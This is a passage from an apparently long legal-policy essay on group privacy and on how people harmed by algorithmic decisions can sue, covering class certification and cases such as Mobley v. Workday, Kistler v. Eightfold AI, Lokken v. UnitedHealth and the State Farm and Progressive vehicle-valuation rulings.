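Data protection law mainly covers information about identifiable people. But a company can learn from anonymous records that people with certain traits are bad risks, then treat anyone with those traits as one. *Group Privacy: New Challenges of Data Technologies* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, examines whether groups need protection of their own. Floridi has compared most people to sardines. The net is meant to catch the shoal, so protecting each fish separately does not address the threat. Taylor's chapter considers mobile phone data from poorer countries, which can endanger a population by revealing where it is moving, even with all names removed.

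Mittelstadt made the most direct case for the privacy of algorithmic groups in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017). An analyst or a program forms an "ad hoc" group by linking people for its own purposes, perhaps only briefly. Unlike members of a union, these people did not choose to join, and unlike most members of an ethnic group, they may not know that they belong. The link still affects how others see and treat them. Mittelstadt argues that such a group has a privacy interest in the identity others construct for it, and that anyone judging whether an analysis is ethical should weigh this interest against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

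A right based on that interest could belong to the group as a single entity or to its members together. The political philosopher Peter Jones calls the first a "corporate" right and the second a "collective" right. A company has a corporate right to a building it owns, even though none of its shareholders owns a room in it. A collective right rests on the members' combined interests. One rejected applicant's interest might be too small to oblige an employer to test its tool for unusual errors, but the interests of all 100,000 applicants might be enough.

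Older theories of group privacy also focused on individuals. The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein, who wrote about a "right to huddle" in 1976, used the term to mean people's freedom to confide in one another and plan together. In the 1990s, the Dutch philosopher Anton Vedder proposed "categorial privacy" for people whom others judge by facts about their group that may not be true of them. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* gives an example of this problem. An electricity company finds that 5% of customers with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years leave owing an average of €1,000. The expected loss is €50 per customer, yet the company demands a €1,000 deposit from all of them, including the 95% who will always pay.

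### A group that does not know it exists

The holder of a right to privacy can usually refuse consent, complain or appoint someone to act for them, but a group like the 50 can do none of these.

Consent is the least realistic. Every applicant belongs to 4,096 of the 531,441 overlapping groups that the twelve features define. If each group had a veto, no employer could process any applications. Complaining is not much easier, because rejected applicants are in much the same position as people who see only their own personalized advertisements. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021), Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that these people can't compare their advertisements with what others see, and so can't tell when to object.

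The members also might not want the same thing. The tool accepted ten of the 50, and those ten might prefer that the employer not change it. In the deposit example, customers who pay reliably would like the company to look at their individual records, while those who expect to leave a debt behind would not. And if the developer retrains the model, the group may no longer exist by the time anyone can ask its members what they want.

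Defenders of group rights can answer that infants have rights that adults exercise for them, and that a regulator could similarly protect a group that was unable to act. This is a good answer to the problem of complaints if the regulator can find the group, for example through an audit. It doesn't solve the problem of consent, because there are too many possible groupings for a guardian to approve each one either. The more plausible version of group privacy therefore puts duties on whoever builds or uses a model, and bases those duties on the members' shared interest. Giving the group its own right seems to add little when nobody can exercise it.

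The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff says "predictive privacy" is violated when someone uses data about many others to predict sensitive information about people, against their will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom. For example, volunteers might disclose their depression to researchers, and a company might use a model trained on their data to detect depression in job applicants who disclosed nothing. The volunteers' consent does not protect the applicants. Data protection law limits the purposes for which personal data can be used. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed extending those limits to trained models, so that a model built for medical research could not simply be reused for hiring.

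Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) moves further from individual consent. She argues that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate, because data about one person reveals things about others. That would protect people who never learn that they have anything in common, but institutions that answer to majorities may overlook a group of 50 people.

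All these proposals need exceptions. A complete ban on learning about groups would have kept researchers from finding that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer. Limiting predictions also does not compensate anyone for a wrong prediction.

### Claims that need no group

A person harmed by a faulty decision may already have a claim that does not depend on her similarity to other people. The details vary by country, but the main elements are fairly simple.

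| Claim | What the claimant generally has to show |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate report, under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A reporting agency issued an inaccurate report because it lacked reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and this harmed her |
| Data protection breach, under the GDPR | An organization broke the regulation and thereby caused her material or other damage |
| Breach of contract | The other party broke an enforceable promise and caused her a loss |
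| Unlawful official decision | A public body exceeded its powers, used an unfair procedure or acted irrationally |
| Unfair practice, under the US Federal Trade Commission Act | A practice causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh |

Claims about inaccuracy work best when a recorded fact is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam script is personal data, but that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers, because they accurately record what the candidate knew on the day. A company could argue by analogy that a low score accurately records what its model produced. It is uncertain whether a bad prediction counts as inaccurate data, so the 50 applicants would have a difficult case, since their recorded facts are all correct.

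Contract law can provide redress for some bad AI judgments. If an insurance policy promises that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is necessary, a customer whose claim was reviewed only by software can argue that the insurer broke the contract. British courts also limit how a party uses discretion that a contract gives it. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer refused to pay a death benefit after concluding that a ship's engineer who disappeared at sea had probably killed himself. The Supreme Court ruled for his widow because the employer did not have good enough evidence for so serious a finding. By the same reasoning, a worker whose contract lets the employer set her bonus might challenge one based on an absurd score. Job applicants usually can't make these arguments because they have no contract with the employer.

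Governments, unlike private companies, have a duty not to act irrationally. This duty helped four single mothers who received Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Their employers paid them near the end of the month, and when payday fell on a weekend, two salaries could arrive in one assessment period and none in the next. The automated system treated them as if their earnings had doubled and then stopped, which cost them money. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *Johnson* that the minister had acted irrationally by not fixing the problem. The women had in common an unlucky combination of payday and assessment dates, and they did not need to show discrimination.

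A ruling like this can change the system for everyone with the same problem. British and American courts reviewing an official decision more often order the government to decide again than to pay damages. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts unlawfully, shows that the sums involved can still be very large.

The rule on unfair practices suits hidden algorithms quite well, since people can't reasonably avoid an injury from a system they don't know about. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Only the commission can enforce this federal rule, though many states let consumers sue under their own laws. The test in the equivalent EU directive is how a practice affects the "average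 consumer", which is hard to apply when someone's complaint is that she isn't average. Both laws are about consumers, so they may not cover job applicants.

### The suit against Eightfold AI

A California case is testing whether credit-reporting law can fill that gap. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing a company whose software assesses candidates for large employers. They filed in state court on 20 January 2026 and want to represent nationwide and California classes, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. The case is now in federal court in Northern California.

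They allege that Eightfold collects information such as social media profiles, location and internet activity to predict each applicant's "likelihood of success". The software allegedly attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone has read the application (complaint summarized in Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). The plaintiffs say this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines broadly as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others for a fee. If they are right, applicants should have received notice and a chance to see and dispute their reports. The suit also relies on California's laws on investigative reports and unfair competition.

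Eightfold denies the allegations. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally to analyze information from applicants (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In July it added that it doesn't compile files from outside sources or sell reports (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). The motion appears undecided. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still described the suit as a test of its legal theory in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

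The source of the data could matter a great deal, because the Act does not treat a company's report of its own dealings with a person as a consumer report. The National Law Review suggests that the court may have to consider this exemption. Federal guidance no longer helps the plaintiffs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the Act could cover employers' use of information from outside companies, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The withdrawal did not change the statute, which the court can interpret for itself.

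TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the case stretches an old law and that legislators should settle the matter. New legislation might well suit hiring software better. But Eightfold itself accepts that the Act applies to reporting agencies whatever technology they use, so the court faces a familiar kind of question, whether a company meets a statutory definition.

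The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the software was biased or even wrong about anyone. A willful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, according to the National Law Review. If the same theory applied to the vendor in the hiring example, the 40 wrongly rejected people could recover between $4,000 and $40,000 in total. But all 100,000 applicants the tool scored would have the same complaint about procedure, so the potential damages would be $10 million to $100 million, enough to attract a lawyer without an expensive search for the 50. In federal court, each person would also need a concrete injury, as the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

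Even a complete victory might not get any of the 40 an interview, because their reports contain no factual errors to dispute.

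## When a shared algorithm gives a class its common question

Kistler and Bhaumik want to sue Eightfold on behalf of other applicants as well as themselves. To do so, they need class certification, which is a US court's permission for named plaintiffs to represent everyone in a defined class. This suits scattered victims because only the named plaintiffs have to know about the harm. If they win, the judgment also covers members who have never heard of the case. In principle, one of the 40 people whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected could win something for the other 39 without finding them.

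### The tests in Rule 23

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts. Every class must meet four requirements:

- Numerosity: the class is so large that naming every member as a plaintiff would be impractical.
- Commonality: the members share a question whose answer helps resolve all their claims at once.
- Typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims are like those of the other members.
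- Adequacy: the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect the other members' interests fairly.

The rule sets no minimum class size. According to Fiveable's *Civil Procedure* study guide, courts generally accept classes of 40 or more and are skeptical of those under 25. Courts are more likely to accept a class if its members live far apart.

The class must also fit one of the types the rule lists. One type covers cases in which separate lawsuits could lead to conflicting rulings. Another covers cases in which the defendant has treated the whole class the same way and the class seeks an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. For example, a court could order the defendant to repair a hiring tool.

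Most claims for money need a damages class, which has two further requirements: common questions must outweigh individual ones (predominance), and a class action must be better than other ways of settling the dispute. Members are entitled to notice and can leave, but the judgment binds those who stay. Some appeals courts also require objective criteria for identifying members, as Forster explains in *Personalized pricing lawsuits face uphill battle for class certification* (2026). The plaintiffs need evidence that they meet all these requirements, and judges examine it closely even when it overlaps with the main dispute.

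### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Commonality was fairly easy to meet until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* in 2011. The named plaintiffs wanted to represent about 1.5 million women who they said had suffered sex discrimination in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left most of these decisions to local managers at its roughly 3,400 stores, with limited oversight from headquarters (Midpage's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*).

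All the women could ask whether Wal-Mart had discriminated against them, but the answer might be yes for a cashier in Texas and no for one in Ohio, because different managers had made the decisions for different reasons. The Court required a shared claim of fact or law whose truth or falsity would settle a central issue for every member "in one stroke". The official summary in U.S. Reports (2011) says the women needed "some glue" to hold together the reasons for millions of decisions. Their expert, a sociologist, testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to sex bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes had affected 0.5% of the decisions or 95%.

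The justices split 5–4 on commonality, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2011). The dissenters argued that the majority should have left differences between the women to the later test for damages classes. All nine justices agreed that the women could not pursue their claims in the type of class meant for injunctions, because they were also seeking back pay.

The Court did accept that if an employer uses a biased test to evaluate applicants, everyone the test might have harmed can meet the commonality requirement. A program that scores all applicants is much like such a test. If Wal-Mart had used one program to decide promotions in all its stores, an expert could have examined it once instead of trying to work out the reasoning of thousands of managers.

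### How automation helps and hinders a class

Legal scholars point out that AI can make class actions easier by standardizing decisions, or harder by tailoring them to individuals. A class is easier to certify when one system replaces many separate decision-makers. Tenants have sued over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords who used to set them separately. The landlords have argued that they received only recommendations and made their own decisions. If they often ignored the software, the tenants have less in common than it first appears.

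A class becomes harder to certify when a company that used to treat everyone alike begins to treat each person differently. Suppose an investment firm replaces its brochure with a chatbot. A court could decide once, for everyone who received the brochure, whether it was misleading. But the chatbot might tell each customer something different. Many chatbots also vary their answers at random, so two customers with the same finances could ask the same question and get different advice.

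Legislators can influence which effect matters more by choosing whom to hold liable, and for what. A developer designs and trains a model once, so a claim about its design is likely to be the same for everyone, but employers use the model's scores in different ways. A suit against a vendor can also cover applicants to hundreds of employers, while a suit against one employer covers only its own applicants. Connecticut has focused on employers. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

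Legislators can also forbid a practice outright, so that nobody has to prove what would have happened without it. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that software had assessed his honesty during a video interview. He argued that this was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. On his theory, everyone who took the interview had the same claim, including those who got the job.

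Sometimes plaintiffs can prove that a fault harmed a group but not which of its members it harmed. In the hiring example, no one can say which of the 40 applicants, about 5 in all, would have been rejected anyway. Running all 40 through a better tool would not identify them, because equally good tools disagree about individuals. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a solution to the same problem in cases of toxic exposure. The defendant pays for the total harm it caused, and the people exposed share the money according to each person's probability of having been harmed by it. If each lost opportunity was worth $2,000, the fault cost the group 35 × $2,000, or $70,000, and each of the 40 would receive $1,750. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach, but legislators could authorize it for faulty algorithms.

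### Personalized prices

Personalized pricing is a hard case because the seller applies the same model to every customer but uses it to set individual prices. An online seller can use a customer's browsing history, past purchases, location and device to estimate the most she will pay, then set her price accordingly. The customers who pay too much may have nothing in common except that the same model set their prices.

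Forster, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects plaintiffs to argue that one model, used under one company policy, produced every price, so a court can rule on the policy without examining each sale. She also expects them to cite price-fixing cases in which courts certified classes even though members had overpaid by different amounts. She expects defendants to argue that injury and loss differ from customer to customer and, if the complaint is that the seller hid the practice, that each customer must show they relied on what the seller said or left out.

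Suppose a shop would normally charge everyone $20 for an item, but its model charges Ana $17, Ben $20 and Carla $26. Only Carla has overpaid, and Ana has saved money. An expert could perhaps estimate the normal price once for the whole class and subtract it from what each person paid to find their loss. The shop would dispute the estimate, and the class would still include people like Ana, who lost nothing.

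The three customers would have identical claims if the law required the shop to disclose personalized pricing and let customers sue when it didn't. New York already requires disclosure of certain algorithmic pricing. Forster's prediction of an "uphill battle" therefore seems more convincing for overcharging claims than for disclosure claims.

### The age collective in Mobley v. Workday

The most advanced test of these ideas in hiring is a suit against Workday, which sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. This made it possible to include a very large group of applicants, but he had to explain why a software company should be legally responsible for its customers' hiring.

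Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 and accepted part of a revised one that July, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's software, which could make the company their agent. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims, which allege that the tools disadvantaged protected groups in practice.

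For the age claim, Mobley sought an opt-in collective, a group suit that binds only those who choose to join. The members must be "similarly situated", and courts in California usually decide this in two steps. In the first, the plaintiff needs only plausible allegations, and success means only that potential members receive notice of the case. In the second, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective.

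Mobley passed the first step in May 2025 in *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin allowed a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 and had not received an "employment recommendation". She treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". The question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for all of them.

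Workday replied that it does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the fit as strong, good, fair or low. A person rated low could count as denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out exactly where to draw the line.

The company also argued that employers choose whether to turn on its AI features, and that the effects would vary with each employer's workforce. Judge Lin answered that the collective included only people whom those features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. If an employer chose the criteria itself and Workday's software merely applied them, the company would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. She also held that plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the overall effect of a single policy, even if the policy does more harm at some employers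 than at others.

That reasoning helps keep a large group in one lawsuit, but overall statistics can hide disparities, as the pymetrics totals did. Plaintiffs who relied only on such totals might lose.

Workday objected that the members had different qualifications. Judge Lin ruled that these differences did not matter at this stage, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not a particular person would have got the job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considered damages. Workday also argued that the group was too big, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Judge Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

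The court let the age claim go forward without finding that the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had met as a "low bar".

### The rulings of 2026

In July 2025, Judge Lin extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, which Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore used different algorithms, and she postponed that question to the second step. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced a deadline of 7 March 2026 for joining (Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026)). More than 15,000 people joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday had predicted.

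The case also showed how much work such a suit takes. In January the U.S. District Court (2026) criticized "troubling delays" and questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to invest enough in gathering evidence. Lawyers who can't or won't do so may fail the adequacy requirement.

In March, Judge Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them.

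Most of the revised claims survived in June, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the state's law could apply to applicants who live elsewhere, which could make a nationwide group easier to assemble. Judge Lin rejected one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

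In the revised disability claim, Jill Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave, or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and then screen people out. A similar argument might help some people with unusual combinations of features. If a tool penalizes employment gaps because they often follow illness, an odd work history may reveal a trait the law protects.

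In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify ordinary classes as well, concerning race, sex, age and disability.

### Workday's November filings

Workday filed two responses on 10 November 2026. One opposes the new classes and the other asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments, on which the judge has not yet ruled:

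- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members, "there is no evidence" that the features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
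- The plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The first two arguments would make the case resemble *Dukes*, with hundreds of employers in place of thousands of store managers. Judge Lin could handle the differences between features by grouping the plaintiffs by feature. The differences between employers would be harder to handle if their recruiters often ignored the software.

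The scores may be missing partly because access to the records is limited. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, find the rating that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. If the records still exist, they could be used to identify which of the 15,000 people belong in the collective. A member who can't find out whether software scored her is in the same position as the applicant who received a short rejection email.

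The lack of age data seems more damaging, since the claim depends on comparing older and younger applicants. Graduation dates might substitute for it. Judge Lin suggested something similar in 2025 as a way to find people to notify.

The comparison between the two sets of employers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications are rejected with or without AI. Employers made just over 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to testimony that the plaintiffs cite (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each set of employers.

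Judge Lin is scheduled to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still pursue their age claims individually, but few are likely to find that worth the cost.

### The claim without a protected group

Suppose Workday's features disadvantaged people with an unusual mix of past jobs instead of people over 40. An expert could still examine one system, and whether it mishandles that mix would have the same answer for everyone. But the plaintiffs could not prove a significant disparity for a protected group, which is the first element of a disparate impact claim. A shared fact supports a class only if some law makes it relevant, and this one would not entitle any of the plaintiffs to relief.

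They would also lose two procedural advantages. Judge Lin held that applicants can sue over unequal competition without showing that they would have got the job, but she relied on discrimination cases, so people who complain that a decision was arbitrary would probably have to show a more concrete loss. The opt-in collective, with its lenient first test, is available for age and wage claims but not for claims of arbitrary treatment.

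The plaintiffs would need a different rule that the vendor or employer had broken in the same way for all of them. The suit against Eightfold relies on the rules for consumer reports. The rule can also come from a contract if the defendant has made a promise to everyone in the class.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage patients have a claim of this kind over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used the estimates to override doctors and end payment for care too early. They put the software's error rate at 90%, based on denials that were overturned when patients appealed. That figure doesn't measure what share of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

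In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced some of the claims but not those for breach of contract (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The plaintiffs say their plan documents promised decisions by doctors and other clinical staff. If UnitedHealth let software decide instead, it broke that promise to patients of every race, sex and age. A court could find a breach without finding that any prediction was inaccurate.

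The common question is how much the software controlled the decisions. If company policy required staff to follow its estimates, that policy would link the denials in a way that nothing linked the decisions in *Dukes*. If staff often departed from the estimates, the court might have to examine each denial. The plaintiffs therefore won an important order in March 2026, when a judge required UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. Even if the same breach affected the whole class, some patients might still have lost coverage after a proper review, which would affect their damages and could threaten predominance.

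The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification. UnitedHealth must respond by 4 March 2027, and the plaintiffs can reply until 5 April. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began, which is a long wait for elderly patients and too late for anyone who needed the care in 2023.

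### Two classes for the hiring example

A lawyer for one of the 40 wrongly rejected applicants could try to represent only the people who share that applicant's combination of features, or everyone the tool screened.

| | The 50 with the rare combination | All 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Common question | Does the tool mishandle this combination? | Did the employer or vendor omit a step that the law requires for everyone? |
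| Numerosity | Close to the usual minimum | Easily met |
| Main evidence | An expert analysis of the tool | Records of the procedure |
| Likely legal basis | None, unless a contract or special statute applies | A law on notice, consumer reports or testing |
| Main weakness | No clear right to a remedy | The 50 have little influence |

The narrow class has a strong common question, which one analysis of the tool could answer. The twelve recorded answers would also identify its members objectively. But ten of the 50 members have nothing to recover because the tool accepted them. Excluding them leaves 40, the usual minimum. An injunction class could seek a repair without meeting the predominance test. Its members would still need a legal right to the repair, and the named plaintiff would probably have to show that she intended to apply again.

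A class of all 10,035 people whom the tool wrongly rejected would be worse than either. Ordinary errors have no shared cause, so the claims have no common answer. The court would also have to decide who was qualified before it could tell who belonged to the class.

The broad class can work if the law required the same step for every applicant, as the Eightfold plaintiffs argue in their case.

The 50 are at risk because they make up only 0.05% of this class. Its lawyers could settle for a small payment to everyone and a promise of better notices, while the employer kept using the faulty tool. If the settlement also gave up all other claims about the tool, it would bind the 40 unless they left the class, and they would see no reason to because they don't know they have a stronger complaint. A judge must approve any settlement, and she could give the 50 their own lawyer, but only if someone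 told her they existed.

The broad class could instead use its size to look for them. As part of a settlement, its lawyers could demand an independent audit that tests the tool on every combination of features. If the audit cost $150,000, the amount assumed earlier for an expert analysis, that would be $1.50 per class member.

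## When individual differences defeat a class

A court may refuse to certify a damages class for lack of predominance even when every member's claim raises the same question about the same software. Predominance requires common questions to outweigh individual ones, so the judge considers how much of the trial the parties could conduct once for everyone and how much they would have to repeat for each person.

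Differences in how much people lost usually don't prevent certification, because a court can settle liability first and work out the amounts later. Certification is harder when some people may have lost nothing. If a program wrongly charged every customer a fee between $5 and $50, they all have a claim and only the amounts vary. But if some customers owed the fee, the court has to find out which ones before it can hold the company liable to any particular customer.

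### One formula, different errors

Lawsuits over wrecked cars have tested this distinction thoroughly. When a car isn't worth repairing, a US insurer typically owes the owner its "actual cash value", which is roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for it just before the accident. State Farm and Progressive estimated this value with software that started from the advertised prices of similar cars and subtracted a few percent because, the insurers say, buyers usually negotiate a discount. The owners reply that online price comparison has largely ended haggling and that the deduction rests on skewed data.

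Suppose the owners are right that the deduction has no basis. Dana, Eli and Farah each own the same model, and similar cars sell for their advertised price of $16,000. The software deducts 5% and the insurer pays each of them $15,200. But Eli's engine was badly worn, which the inspection missed, and Farah's car had rare features that the software didn't count.

| | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
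| Insurer's payment | $15,200 | $15,200 | $15,200 |
| What the car was really worth | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| Underpayment | $800 | None (overpaid by $200) | $2,800 |
| Refund of the deduction | $800 | $800 | $800 |

The same unjustified step reduced all three payments by $800, yet the insurer paid Eli more than his car was worth. Refunding the deduction would compensate Dana exactly, give Eli money he isn't owed and leave Farah $2,000 short. Whether the three can sue together depends on what the insurer promised them. If it promised a sound method, it broke that promise to all three, but if it promised only the right amount, Eli has no claim.

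### The Progressive rulings of 2025

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, have mostly taken the second view. In July 2025, the Third Circuit reversed the certification of two classes of Pennsylvania drivers in *Leon Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co*. Progressive's software calculated a car's market value from advertised prices and reduced it by an average of 6.7%. The insurer then averaged the result with a figure from a published price guide and adjusted that average for the car's condition and earlier damage.

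The Third Circuit accepted that lowering the software estimate always lowers the final payment. But Progressive broke its contract only if the payment fell below the car's true value, and the later steps could prevent that. For example, a 6.7% deduction would reduce a software estimate of $15,000 to $13,995. If the price guide put the car at $16,000, the average would be just under $15,000, and an owner whose car was worth $14,900 would have lost nothing. Each owner had to prove underpayment to win, so the court treated it as a question of liability and not only of the amount of damages.

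In *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Ins. Co.* (September 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to certify a similar class in Arizona. The owners objected that the data behind the deduction left out cars that had sold for more than their advertised price. The majority answered that neither Arizona law nor the policy prohibited the deduction. Progressive had also shown that at least two proposed members did better under its software than they would have under other valuation sources, and the majority thought that barring Progressive from raising this defense would probably violate due process.

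The same court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled for owners a year earlier in *Jama v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (2024). The *Ambrosio* majority distinguished that case because Washington State's rules forbid negotiation deductions altogether, so each owner there could claim the amount the insurer had deducted without having the car valued again.

Judge Evan Wallach dissented in *Ambrosio*. He read the policy's statement that actual cash value "is determined by the market value, age, and condition" of the car as a promise about method, and argued that Progressive broke it for everyone by using one-sided data. He also objected to comparing Progressive's payments with price guides it had never used for Arizona customers. He wrote that the majority's reasoning would let an insurer defeat a class by pointing to lower values picked by a monkey throwing darts.

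His objection to the price guides is persuasive, because an insurer that can choose a measure of value afterwards will choose one that makes its payments look generous. But the objection doesn't solve the problem of someone like Eli, whose car was worth less than he received.

### The State Farm ruling of 2026

The largest of these disputes concerned 90,000 vehicles in Tennessee. Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan was damaged beyond repair in a 2019 accident. State Farm used Audatex software, which found four similar vans advertised for $15,800 to $18,803 and took $790 to $940 off each price for "typical negotiation". It then adjusted the prices for mileage and features and averaged them to get $14,490, which Clippinger accepted. She later sued on behalf of other customers, and a district judge certified the class.

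In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by 10 votes to 7 in *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co*. The majority assumed that the owners shared a common question, whether the deduction reflected how people buy used cars. But the answer would not show whether State Farm had underpaid any particular owner. State Farm might have paid some owners full value even if the deduction was generally wrong, and paid others too little even if it was generally right. A jury would have to examine each car's condition, mileage and features, and the majority concluded that this work would dominate the trial.

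The district judge planned to avoid 90,000 separate valuations by rerunning every step of State Farm's own calculation except the negotiation deduction and treating the difference as each owner's loss. The majority rejected the plan under the Rules Enabling Act, a federal law that prevents procedural rules from changing substantive rights. In an individual suit, State Farm could use an appraiser or other price data to show that it had paid enough, and it kept that right when its customers sued together.

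The majority added that the plan would hurt some owners, and Clippinger's van was its best example. After she sued, State Farm invoked a policy clause that sends disputes to three appraisers. They valued the van at $14,432, $17,757 and $18,476, and two of them settled on the highest figure. State Farm paid her over $4,000 more, whereas the judge's formula would have given her less than $1,000.

Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote for the seven dissenters. State Farm had already considered each car's mileage, features and condition, and both sides accepted every step of its method except one subtraction. She argued that if the subtraction was unjustified and the rest of the calculation was right, removing it would give the right value, and everyone in the class had received too little. State Farm could still dispute individual amounts later. She noted that the company had conceded that the majority's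 approach could block a class action even if an insurer had orangutans choose its valuations.

Clippinger's own appraisal weakens the dissent's argument, because the negotiation deduction explains less than a quarter of the gap between the software's figure and the final one. Either something else in the calculation was also wrong or the appraisers were. But the majority's alternative, individual trials, might not be more accurate than the formula, since the experts disagreed by about $4,000 over one van, more than four times the disputed deduction. Trials would certainly be slower, because at one hour per car and 2,000 hours a year, a court would need 45 years to value 90,000 cars.

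The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reads the decision as a sign that the court is skeptical of creative mathematical proof. But that skepticism depends heavily on state law. In 2020 the same court allowed Kentucky homeowners to use a refund formula against State Farm. Kentucky law prohibited the deduction they challenged and treated any other overestimate as a mistake in the customer's favor, so the insurer had no right to recalculate each claim. Tennessee law had no such rule.

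### The same deduction before an Arkansas jury

A class of State Farm customers in Arkansas took the same complaint to trial in *Chadwick v. State Farm*, in the Eastern District of Arkansas. In June 2025, the jury found that the deduction had broken the company's contract with Rose Chadwick and every other class member. It measured each person's loss as the difference between the software's valuation with the deduction and without it, the method the Sixth Circuit later rejected.

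The case shows why these owners needed a class. Their lawyer, Brian Glasser, said in *Jury Finds State Farm Breached Contract to Pay Cash Value of Totaled* (Cousins, 2025) that working out what the software did had cost half a million dollars, while a typical owner had lost about $600. Spread over about 37,000 class members, the investigation cost less than $14 each.

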